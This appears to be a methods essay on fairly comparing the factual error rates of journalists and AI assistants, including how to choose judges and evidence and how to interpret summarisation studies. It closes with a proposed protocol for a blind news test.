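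The scales in use measure different things. Maier asked the people in the stories how serious the errors were, and the EBU asked journalists whether readers could be misled. The three grades that Hagar and colleagues used, from mild to alarming, depend mainly on how far a statement departs from the evidence. A fabricated detail about an article's intended audience could rank high on that scale but mislead hardly anyone. Researchers therefore can't convert ratings from one scale to another. Even on Maier's scale, an error rated 6 need not be twice as bad as one rated 3.

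The best solution is to publish the counts by kind and severity beside any single figure, so readers can apply their own weights. The table for the invented example might look like this.

| Errors per 1,000 claims | Reporters, minor | Reporters, major | AI, minor | AI, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, spelling and titles | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Numbers, units and dates | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Quotations | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
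| Outdated facts | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions given as fact | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Of which inherited from a source | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

An editor reading this table would know that a spell-checker might remove a good part of the reporters' errors, and that somebody should check every quotation and date in the assistant's copy. She could not have learned this from the comparisons of 22 against 16 and 30 against 40.

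The main drawback is that the counts are small. If the reporters and the assistant were equally likely to make major errors, and eight such errors occurred, a split at least as lopsided as two to six would come up about 29% of the time. Most of the other cells have even smaller counts. A study designed to compare major errors specifically would need several thousand claims from each side.

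## Choosing the judges and the evidence they check against

When reporters rather than their sources decide what counts as an error, a newspaper's error rate can fall by two-thirds. In San Jose, sources found mistakes in 47% of 270 stories. Tillinghast put their complaints to the reporters who had written the stories, leaving out headlines, which reporters don't usually write. The reporters rejected 78% of the 200 complaints. They accepted only about 44, so even if each of those came from a different story, no more than 16% of the stories contained an error that the reporter would admit. (Tillinghast put it at two stories in ten, apparently by treating a fifth of the complaints as a fifth of the stories.)

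Neither figure is the true error rate, since both groups had something to defend. The reporters conceded 46% of the complaints about facts but only 5% of those about omissions, emphasis and misquotation. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints against them, while younger ones accepted 14%. Unless the older reporters were much sloppier, some of the younger ones were probably denying real mistakes. As Stray argues, an error check has to be independent of the original reporting, or it won't reveal anything the reporter didn't already know.

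Accuracy can mean that a report matches independent records, that it is consistent with itself and with other reports, or that it matches what the people involved perceived. Porlezza takes these three meanings from the media scholar McQuail. Consistency is the easiest to check, but a text that repeats the same wrong death toll throughout would pass. Record comparison tests accuracy in the first sense, and source surveys test it in the third.

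### What people in the story can judge

Sources are most reliable on facts about themselves and facts they supplied. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) lists 18 complaints from sources about facts, with the reporters' verdicts. Eleven concerned the source personally or information the source had provided. Reporters conceded ten of those, including a misspelled "Jimenez" and a $2.5 million loss printed as $250,000, but only two of the other seven. These are examples rather than a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect.

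Paraphrases are harder to judge. The adviser to a college newspaper complained about a story on whether the paper would accept liquor advertisements, because he had talked only about beer and wine. The reporter replied that they were "all in the same alcoholic bag". A third person could settle this by choosing a definition of liquor, but the adviser and the reporter each had a reason to prefer their own.

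Some complaints aren't about accuracy. A judge who had overturned a city's fireworks ban agreed that the story about his ruling was accurate and quoted him correctly, but objected that it made him look insensitive to the risk of fire. Tillinghast also cites a survey in which sources reported errors in 42% of stories based on a single source and 52% of stories based on several. The stories with several sources may have contained more errors. But people also dislike reading what their opponents told the reporter, so a newspaper could improve its score in a source survey by interviewing fewer people.

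Porlezza and colleagues report that, in Blankenburg's survey, sources also went easier on reporters they knew. This would bias a comparison with AI if researchers sent both newspaper stories and AI answers to the people named in them. A mayor might forgive a slip by a reporter she has dealt with for ten years, but a chatbot wouldn't benefit from that familiarity.

Other errors go unreported because the people in the story don't much mind them. Porlezza cites interviews by Palmer in which people who had been in the news often cared more about having appeared, and in what circumstances, than about accuracy. So source surveys can miss real errors as well as count some that aren't errors. They are still the best way to check names, job titles and quotations from unrecorded interviews. A study could ask sources about those and leave the rest of the story to other judges.

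### Records and fact-checks

Kocher and Shaw proposed record comparison in 1979 as a firmer alternative. Researchers compare what a newspaper printed with an official record that they have "stipulated in advance" as certain. Fixing the record in advance stops them from choosing one after seeing which side it would favour.

This method can check only part of a news story because, as Porlezza and colleagues point out, most of the information has no counterpart in an official record. Official records include election results but not remarks made over the telephone, so the method misses most misquotations. If records cover 40% of the claims in a set of stories and show that 2% of those are wrong, the stories contain at least 0.8 errors per 100 claims, but the error rate among the other 60% is unknown. A study should therefore report the share of claims its records covered, separately for the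 human and AI texts, since a text full of figures is easier to check than one full of opinions.

MediaWell, a site of the US Social Science Research Council, describes a more recent approach in which Kasper Welbers links newspaper coverage to databases of events. This can show whether newspapers distort the picture of what happens, for example by covering some kinds of event far more than others, which they can do without printing anything false.

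Records also change. Several of the San Jose reporters said a disputed number had been correct when they obtained it. The EBU dealt with this by dating every AI answer and telling its journalists to judge it on the facts as of that day. Any comparison of human and AI answers to questions about a developing story needs the same rule.

The 2009 Irish study used both a source survey and a fact-check. Few of its sources considered the errors they found serious, and the researchers suggested that the industry might see this as "welcome news", according to Porlezza and colleagues. But the fact-check found errors in 29 of 54 items. These results are compatible because the survey finding is about how serious the errors were, not how common. Newspapers could have often misspelled street names but rarely got anything important wrong, or sources could have overlooked serious errors. These figures can't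 show which happened. The fact-check was also small, with a sampling margin of about 13 percentage points either way.

Researchers could learn much more by putting the same stories through both methods. Suppose sources find 30 errors, fact-checkers find 40, and 20 errors are on both lists. The sources found half of the fact-checkers' errors. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 30 errors are half of the total, which must be 60. The two lists contain 50 different errors between them, so about ten escaped everybody. In general, if the two groups find a and b errors, with c in common, the estimated total is

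N = ab / c.

Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimated number of errors is too low if some errors are obvious to everyone, and too high if the two groups tend to notice different kinds of error.

### Journalists judging AI answers

The EBU trained its journalists more thoroughly than most studies train their judges. The journalists received written and video briefings, definitions of each criterion and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". Project teams rechecked the "significant" ratings and resolved inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and, where necessary, consulting the journalist who had marked the answer. A central team then checked the data again.

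The EBU does not report in its account of its methods how often two journalists would have independently reached the same verdict. Each journalist marked an average of about eleven answers, too few for a strict marker's severity to even out within her batch. Having a second journalist mark a hundred of the answers would have shown how much the verdicts depended on the marker.

Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer. Every broadcaster also marked answers from all four, so a strict broadcaster was strict with all of them. But strictness still affects the overall 45% figure. It also affects comparisons between languages, because the journalists who marked the Finnish answers generally didn't mark the Portuguese ones.

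The journalists still knew that an AI system had written everything they read. They had to judge, for example, whether the sources "the assistant" provided supported its claims. This didn't undermine a comparison among assistants, but the EBU couldn't have secretly included human answers without rewriting the questionnaire. A journalist who knows she is looking for AI mistakes may read more suspiciously than she would read a colleague's copy.

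On the questionnaire, many of the journalists also judged how AI systems had used their own employer's work, including whether an answer had misreproduced its content or attributed opinions to it. They were well qualified to do this. Somebody at Radio France, for example, will recognise a Radio France comedy segment that an assistant has mistaken for news. But many of their employers normally block AI companies from their websites, and the EBU calls on policymakers in its report to hold AI developers to account. Like people named in newspaper stories, the journalists know the material but have a stake in the verdict. This doesn't show that they marked unfairly. A study could reduce the problem by having each broadcaster's journalists check how their own content was used, while journalists from elsewhere judge whether the answer is true.

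### A blind test of two encyclopaedias

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of science entries in Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. It is a useful precedent because the same experts judged both kinds of text without knowing which was which. Nature's news staff sent out 50 pairs of entries, each to an expert on the subject, and got back 42 usable reviews. In these they counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors.

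The difference is less certain than it looks. If errors occurred independently and equally often in both encyclopaedias, a gap of 39 or more would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev alone had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without that entry, the probability rises to about 9%, and any clustering of errors in the other entries would raise it further.

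Britannica demanded a retraction from Nature. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), it complained that one expert had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and had listed omissions that the rest of the article covered. It also said that Nature had created an entry on the aldol reaction in organic chemistry by joining passages from two Britannica articles with a clause of its own.

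Britannica also objected that nobody had checked the experts' claims. One expert had corrected the name of an Italian town from "Crotone" to "Crotona", although the US authority on geographic names preferred Britannica's spelling. Checking the authority's records would have quickly settled the question. Other criticisms were matters of taste. An expert wanted the article on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, to include the chemical equation, and Nature counted its absence as an omission. Britannica thought a description in words was enough for the general reader.

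Nature (2006) refused to retract. It said it had used excerpts from both encyclopaedias to keep the entries to comparable lengths, and admitted it had not checked the experts' claims. In a longer reply, Nature accepted that the joined passages on the aldol reaction might have confused the expert, but said two of the four inaccuracies found there were factual errors unrelated to the joining. It also pointed out that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors. Its main defence was that the experts didn't know which encyclopaedia each entry came from, so their honest mistakes would have affected both counts equally.

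That is a good defence of the finding that Wikipedia had more errors, but a weaker one of the claim that it came "close" to Britannica. Suppose judges find a share s of a text's t real errors and add f false alarms. They will report

st + f

errors on average. When f is the same for both texts, it cancels out of the difference between them, but not out of the ratio. Even perfectly fair false alarms make two texts look more alike in relative terms than they are.

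| Errors counted | Wikipedia | Britannica | Wikipedia's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Nature published them | 162 | 123 | 32% |
| After removing one false alarm per entry | 120 | 81 | 48% |
| After removing half of Britannica's only | 162 | 62 | 161% |
| After removing half of each | 81 | 62 | about 31% |

The third row shows roughly what would happen if Nature had accepted every objection from Britannica while nobody scrutinised Wikipedia's list in the same way. Britannica employed editors and had a commercial reason to contest the errors attributed to it. A company selling an AI assistant would have the same advantage over a group of freelance reporters, so either both sides should be able to appeal or neither should.

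Nature's defence has two further gaps. Its news staff decided which of the experts' comments to count, and Nature claimed only that the experts, not the staff, were blind to each entry's source. Some experts may also have guessed the source. Several commented that the Wikipedia entry they had read was poorly structured and confusing, which in 2005 was a fairly good clue that it came from Wikipedia. Today, headings, bullet points and an offer of further help can reveal that a chatbot wrote the text.

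### How often judges agree

Only one expert reviewed each pair of encyclopaedia entries, so Nature couldn't tell how many errors a second expert would have found. Using two judges solves this only if the study measures their agreement sensibly. Suppose two people each read the same 100 claims and mark three as wrong, with no overlap. They agree on 94 of the claims, which sounds excellent, but they don't agree on any of the errors.

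Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of claims on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each marked errors at random at her usual rate. Here pₑ is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so κ is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If the judges had two of their three errors in common, they would agree on 98 claims and κ would be about 0.66. The ordinary percentage would have risen by only four points.

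Published studies often don't report how much their judges agreed. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people judged longer texts written by AI. They looked for 20 details that a reader would need to understand or repeat the evaluation, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven. Of the papers with more than one judge, about half gave a measure of agreement. About half of all the papers described the instructions the judges had received, and 9% reported statistical measures such as a margin of uncertainty. None of the research teams had calculated in advance how many texts they needed.

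These omissions can hide biased judges and disputed errors. Among the papers that described their judges, 13% had used the paper's own authors, who would usually want a particular system to win. About 30% of papers explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote. A two-to-one vote then counts the same as a unanimous one, so readers can't tell a clear error from a disputed one. For a news comparison, the simplest remedy is to publish two error rates for each side, one for errors that both judges found and one for errors that at least one found.

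Low agreement doesn't always mean bad judging. Mei and colleagues note that it can come from unclear instructions or from questions on which reasonable people differ. Two careful journalists could disagree about whether an answer on climate policy has enough context, but they should rarely disagree about a date. A study should therefore report agreement separately for factual and subjective errors. Even checking whether papers contain certain details is harder than it sounds. Mei and colleagues' assistants matched the lead researchers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of only 0.51. (A sample passage in the same paper, meant as a model of good reporting, gives 73% and 0.54.)

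### AI systems as judges

Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also used AI judges, which are cheap and don't get tired. A fifth of those papers used them to rate qualities that no person had checked. Mei and colleagues used AI to select papers too, with three models voting on whether each one was relevant. When people read 356 of the selected papers, they found that 72 should not have been included.

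AI judges do much better when given the evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to match the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which uses six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Working from memory, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every label equally. Random guessing would score 0.17 at best. Web search helped some models, but inconsistently.

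The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The summaries presumably made PolitiFact's verdict fairly plain, so the models were mostly applying a judgment that people had already made. An AI judge can still be useful this way. It could check a summary against its source document, or do a first pass over news answers using a file of evidence. Newer models may be better at finding the evidence themselves, but a study should test that before relying on it.

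The choice of evidence can also introduce bias. When DeVerna's models searched the web, nearly all the sources they cited were credible, but the mix leaned politically left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, their search tools or the information available online caused the lean.

AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers and text from their own model. If the judge and the assistant share a model, the second preference would favour the assistant over the people it is compared with. They may also share mistakes. For example, a judge whose training data end before Pope Francis's death could pass an answer that names him as the current pope. An AI judge should therefore come from a different developer than the assistant, and people should check a sample of both the answers it passes and those it fails.

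Researchers can test any judge, human or AI, by planting errors. Suppose they add 50 false details to the reporters' texts and 50 to the assistant's, and the judges catch 40 of those in the reporters' texts and 30 of those in the assistant's. The judges also find 16 real errors by the reporters and 15 by the assistant. Dividing these counts by the share of planted errors caught gives estimates of 20 real errors for the reporters and 25 for the assistant, so the assistant goes from having fewer errors than the reporters to having more. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so researchers should plant the kinds of error that each side makes.

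### A procedure for both sides

The same judges should mark the human and AI answers to each question, in random order. This is fairer than using separate panels, and it takes less time, because a judge who has spent two hours establishing a death toll can check both sets of answers against it. Two judges should mark each answer independently. Neither should work for the AI company or for a news organisation whose reporters are taking the test.

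For every question, the organisers should prepare one file of evidence, including any official record they will treat as final and the date on which the facts must hold. If a judge finds new evidence, it should be added to the file and used to check both answers. Every verdict of "wrong" should cite evidence from the file. Judges should also be free to answer "can't tell". Without that option they will have to guess, probably in favour of whichever answer sounds more confident.

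Someone who isn't judging should remove names, logos and offers of further help, and put all the answers into the same layout. Asking both sides for plain paragraphs of a set length at the start is better than rewriting their answers afterwards, because an organiser who edits the text can end up testing the edited version instead of the original, as the aldol entry showed. Links need a common format, but they have to stay if the study counts sourcing errors.

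When the two judges disagree, a third should review the disputed claim and the evidence without knowing who wrote the claim. Both sides should then get the list of their alleged errors and the same number of days to appeal, and the third judge should also decide the appeals blind. The organisers should publish the error counts from before and after appeals. They should also get the judges' permission in advance to publish their full reports. Nature withheld its experts' reports because the experts had expected confidentiality.

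Finally, the organisers should ask the judges to guess which answers came from the AI. With equal numbers of human and AI answers, judges who can't tell will be right about half the time. If they are right 80 times in 100, removing the labels has done little to hide the source. The organisers can then compare the marks for AI answers that the judges took for human work with the marks for those they recognised. If the recognised answers have many more errors, either the judges were harsher on answers they thought were AI, or the errors themselves led them to guess AI. A third judge who sees only the individual claims can help tell which.

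## Comparing summaries written by people and by AI

It is easier to compare human and AI errors in summaries than in news answers, because both sides can work from the same document and a judge can check both against it. Two of the many such comparisons reached opposite conclusions. A 2023 study found far more unsupported sentences in people's summaries than in GPT-4's, but a 2026 study found that people's summaries were more accurate than those of five much newer models. Since AI improved a great deal in between, the reversal must be due mostly to how the researchers checked the summaries or which human summaries they used.

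### The results from 2023 and 2026

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected 50 items for each of five tasks, all too recent for GPT-4 to have seen in training. Annotators counted the hallucinated sentences in the human summaries and in GPT-4's. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if it contradicted the source or added information that wasn't in it. The numbers for each kind below are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

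| Task | Human, contradicts source | Human, absent from source | GPT-4, contradicts source | GPT-4, absent from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news story | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Several news stories | 17 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| English news into Chinese | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Dialogue | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Computer code | 5 | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 107 | 26 | 17 |

People wrote 151 hallucinated sentences and GPT-4 wrote 43. Sentences containing material absent from the source account for 90 of the difference of 108. These are counts rather than rates, so whichever side wrote more sentences had more chances to make errors. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

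*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded conference talks and EU laws. Crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. The human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

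Four automated fact-checking methods then split the summaries into claims and checked each one against both the source and the web. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly four to thirteen more supported claims per hundred. All four methods used GPT-5.4 to do the checking, so any bias should have favored its own summaries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the human lead is probably out of date.

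### When the writer knows more than the source

Suppose a local paper reports that the council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library. A journalist summarises the article in one sentence: "On Tuesday the council voted 7–4 to close the town's only library, which opened in 1911." The article doesn't mention other libraries or the opening date. The library is the town's only one, but it opened in 1921, and the vote was actually 6–5.

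| Claim | Checked against the article only | Checked against outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the library | Correct | Correct |
| The vote was 7–4 | Correct | Wrong |
| The town has no other library | Wrong | Correct |
| The library opened in 1911 | Wrong | Wrong |

Checking the summary against the article alone measures faithfulness, so it counts the journalist's true background knowledge as an error and misses the wrong vote, which she copied from the article. Checking against outside knowledge measures factuality. The error rate is 50% under both rules, but only the opening date is wrong under both.

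Whether claims are checked only against the source or against outside evidence can decide who has the lower error rate. Suppose that in every 100 claims, journalists add ten from their own knowledge, nine of them true, while an AI system adds four, one of them true. Each also misstates two claims from the source, which is itself accurate. A source-only check counts every addition as an error, so it finds 12 errors by the journalists and six by the AI. An outside check counts only the false additions and the misstated claims, so it finds three errors by the journalists and five by the AI. Under the outside check, the journalists make fewer errors as long as more than 70% of their additions are true.

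Pu and colleagues didn't report how many of the added sentences were true, but their counts limit how much checking them against outside sources could have changed the results. In the best case for the human writers, all their additions were true and only their contradictions were errors. They would then have had five errors in the code summaries, against six to nine for GPT-4, reversing the result. For single news stories, either could have had fewer errors. For sets of news stories, people would still have had 17 errors, against three to five for GPT-4. The source-only rule therefore explains most, but not all, of the human excess in 2023.

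Liu and colleagues reran the automated check with web search turned off and report the results in an appendix. The human summaries still scored higher than the AI summaries on four of the five kinds of source. For news, they scored 0.816 against an AI average of 0.751. They scored lower only on scientific papers, at 0.689 against 0.741. The human summaries of those papers were news articles for the general public, which often explained things the papers left unexplained. With web search on, the human score for scientific papers rose to about the same level as the human scores for the other four kinds of source.

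Taken literally, the news scores mean that about 18 of every 100 human claims and 25 of every 100 AI claims lacked support in the articles. That seems far too many for writers who had the articles in front of them, so the automated methods probably flagged many claims that were in fact supported. If this affected human and AI summaries equally, it wouldn't have created the gap between them, but the error rates themselves aren't usable as a baseline.

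The crowd workers' ratings don't isolate faithfulness either. Their instructions were to check claims against the source first, but also to accept general knowledge they could verify elsewhere, so Liu and colleagues' faithfulness ratings partly measure factuality.

AI systems add true background too. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an addition "benign" if the source doesn't support it but general knowledge or logic does, and a reader would find it acceptable. The researchers had people label summaries by ten AI models, choosing ones that automated detectors disagreed about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but joint seventh when benign and questionable ones also counted. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from fifth to joint second.

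Judging is harder when annotators have to allow for true additions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 on clear cases and 0.58 when they had to separate acceptable, questionable and unwanted summaries. Even the 0.75 came after a round of discussion, and without that round agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

### Borrowed summaries and commissioned ones

The other likely explanation is that the human summaries differed. Pu and colleagues collected theirs from the same kinds of sources as earlier datasets, including the *Daily Mail*'s website. The news summaries were not written for the test or under its rules. A writer summarising a running story for a website may well have read articles that the researchers didn't collect, and any details taken from those would count as hallucinations. For the Chinese task, the "human" summaries were English ones translated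 by Google Translate and corrected by a graduate student.

Most of the 2026 comparison also used existing summaries, but Liu and colleagues commissioned 120 new ones as a check, 24 for each of the five kinds of source. They gave 81 crowd workers the same instructions as the AI models and up to two hours per summary. The workers could consult outside sources such as Wikipedia to understand the material, but could not use AI.

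The human lead in faithfulness was larger with the new summaries for all five kinds of source. For news, it grew from 0.32 to 0.38 points. Liu and colleagues think the AI models may have seen the older summaries in training, which would have hidden part of the human advantage. But the new writers had the test's instructions, which the original writers didn't see, and that alone could have raised their scores. The increases were small (0.03 to 0.08 points), so some may be due to chance. The lead itself is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared for every kind of source.

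This is the most direct recent evidence on news, but it rests on 24 sets of articles. Two hours is generous for a set of news articles, but some of the novels may run past 100,000 characters, which most people couldn't read in that time. A ban on AI is also hard to enforce when people work at home.

Summaries commissioned from people aren't always rated higher than AI summaries. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which professional freelancers wrote new summaries of news stories, and judges rated the AI's about as good. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall rating can mix up accuracy with fluency, at which AI is strong. That is plausible and a good reason to score accuracy separately.

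Liu and colleagues also asked the five models to write an abstract of the team's paper, and marked eight errors in the results, including "eight metrics" instead of seven and "FactCheck" instead of FaStFact, the name of a method. One of the eight may not be an error. Gemini wrote that when models judged their own summaries, this mainly inflated the scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The team marked that wrong, saying the inflation was in coherence and conciseness. But by their own figures, self-judging narrowed the human lead by an average of 0.14 points for faithfulness, 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness, so Gemini was right at least about faithfulness. The human abstract shown beside Gemini's may not be purely human, since the team used GPT-5.4 to polish the paper's language.

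### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can get every name and number right and still overstate a study's findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three kinds of overstatement: dropping a limit on who the finding covers, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for this group, but left out the doses and the 26-week period.

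For the human comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad generalisation, but the experts' summaries were not. Peters and Chin-Yee describe these models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain one.

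That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI share at about 68%, a little over twice as high. The gap may also reflect house style. Top medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, so an expert who follows that convention avoids one of the three faults without being more careful. The experts were also writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

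The comparison with people also left out the AI models that did best elsewhere. When ten models summarised abstracts, the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised DeepSeek's rate of newly broadened conclusions from 29% to 67%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 14% to 8%. Giving every model the same instructions can therefore still favour some models over others.

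The widest gap between people and AI comes from a 2024 trial for ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator. The human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the AI summaries 35, according to the trial report quoted by Riotact (2024). iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* adds that the AI model was Llama 2 and that nobody had told the five assessors AI was involved, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it. The points covered several qualities, so they can't be converted into an error rate. ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, and the result is of little use for judging today's models.

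### Summaries written by doctors

Some of the most careful comparisons come from medicine, and one of them shows what can go wrong when judges see only the AI's sources. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), 21 emergency physicians compared pairs of one-sentence summaries for 99 patients. GPT-4o had written one summary in each pair, and the doctor who treated the patient had written the other. The physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries more accurate, at 4.18 out of 5 against 3.40 for the doctors'.

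The reviewers checked both sentences against the notes available to GPT-4o, which came from an earlier hospital stay. The treating doctors had also met the patients. One reviewer rejected a doctor's summary because the patient was "not actually on oxygen". The doctor may have meant that the patient was on oxygen on arrival, but the reviewer had no way of knowing. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 pairs in which the doctor and GPT-4o gave different reasons for the visit, and they say the remaining gap is probably an upper bound on the AI's true advantage.

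In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians at a Dutch hospital rate each of 292 pairs of summaries without access to the full patient records. The median correctness score was 5 out of 5 for both the AI and the physician summaries, and the raters noticed no hallucinations. Without the record, though, a clinician can spot an implausible dose but will miss a wrong date that looks plausible. The study is therefore weak evidence that the summaries were equally accurate, and even weaker evidence that the AI invented nothing.

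The Dutch study provides more evidence about omissions. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204, and the raters found the AI summaries less complete. Both raters trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, doctors' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and AI notes scored 4.52. Overall ratings can hide such differences in correctness. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), doctors' and AI summaries of 100 hospital stays were comparable in overall quality, even though the AI summaries contained more errors.

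*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) has the best design for a news study to follow. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with citations, and three AI models answered the same ten questions. Each specialist then scored the answers to five questions they hadn't written about, without knowing who or what had written each answer. Scores started at ten and dropped by one point for each flaw, so the points lost for correctness are a count of errors. The specialists lost 0.86 points per summary, Anthropic's Sonnet 0.88 and GPT-4o 1.84.

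The specialists and Sonnet scored about the same overall, but they apparently made different kinds of error. Judges deducted 0.18 points from the specialists for misinterpreting the literature. If the deductions add up as the scoring rules imply, the specialists lost another 0.68 points for content or citations that looked made up. Sonnet lost about 0.58 points for misinterpretation and 0.30 for apparent invention. It would be surprising if leading specialists invented more than an AI model did. Some of them may have drawn on clinical experience that they couldn't cite, which would again mean that judges had counted background knowledge as error.

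Editing can also change the result. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 hospital admissions, in which junior doctors edited drafts written by AI and by other doctors. They changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), which appears to report the same pilot, the editors were ten residents working under time pressure.

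### A protocol for news summaries

A fair test should use articles of varying length published on the day of the test, so that no AI model can have seen an existing summary in training. In a study by Liu and colleagues, AI judges rated summaries of scientific papers, and the human-written summaries scored higher on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 for the longest third. A result from short news items may therefore not hold for long investigations.

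The organisers should commission the human summaries from the people whose work the AI would replace and give them as much time as they usually have, preferably in a supervised room where they can't use AI. The writers and the AI need the same written instructions, which should state the intended reader, the word limit and whether background information is welcome. If the organisers refine the AI's prompt on practice articles, the writers should get the same articles to practise on, with feedback.

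The human writers and the AI should also have the same access to outside sources. If the summaries may include background, both should record the source of each added fact in a separate note. Judges can then check the background a reporter adds instead of marking it wrong because it isn't in the article. They still have to open the AI's references, since some may not exist.

Before anyone writes a summary, two editors should agree on a list of facts that a good summary of each article must include. Otherwise, a writer can lower her error rate by leaving out anything difficult, such as a disputed death toll. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of newborn babies' hospital records, scores doctors' and AI summaries against the same full record and sorts failures into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. Judges of news summaries can use the same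 categories, but they should also divide the unsupported assertions into true and false ones.

Each claim then gets one verdict on whether the article supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and another on whether it is true. If we take the earlier invented example and add one error that each side copied from the articles, the results might look like this.

| | Journalists | AI |
|---|---|---|
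| Contradicts the article and is false | 2 | 2 |
| Absent from the article but true | 9 | 1 |
| Absent from the article and false | 1 | 3 |
| Supported by the article but false | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness errors per 100 claims | 12 | 6 |
| Factual errors per 100 claims | 4 | 6 |
| Required facts left out, per 100 | 15 | 25 |

A publisher that wants summaries to contain only what is in the article would prefer the AI here, even though the AI leaves out more, while a publisher that mainly wants its readers to end up with true beliefs would prefer the journalists. If the instructions had banned background information, the nine true additions would violate them but still wouldn't be factual errors.

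The study would need about 1,900 claims each from people and the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between four and six factual errors per 100 claims. At ten claims per summary, that means 190 summaries from each, and more if errors cluster in the same summaries. Lozano and colleagues' judges spent over 120 hours on 200 assessments, or about 36 minutes each. At that pace, two judges who each marked all 380 summaries would need about 456 hours in total, though a news summary should be quicker to check than a review of the medical literature.

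## Running one test on journalists and AI news assistants

Nobody appears to have published a test in which journalists and AI assistants answer the same news questions and the same judges mark both. The Stanford audit by Suzgun and colleagues already has much of what such a test needs: new questions every day, six chatbots answering at the same time, and public code and data. It would have to add journalists and replace multiple choice with free-text answers.

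Medicine offers a closer model. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), six general practitioners answered 200 multiple-choice questions and worked through 70 patient cases. They had a quiet room and nearly the same instructions as the AI models, and the researchers scored both by the same rules. A news test could copy this set-up but would need more participants, because the researchers grouped the doctors by experience into three pairs, so one poor performer would make up half a group.

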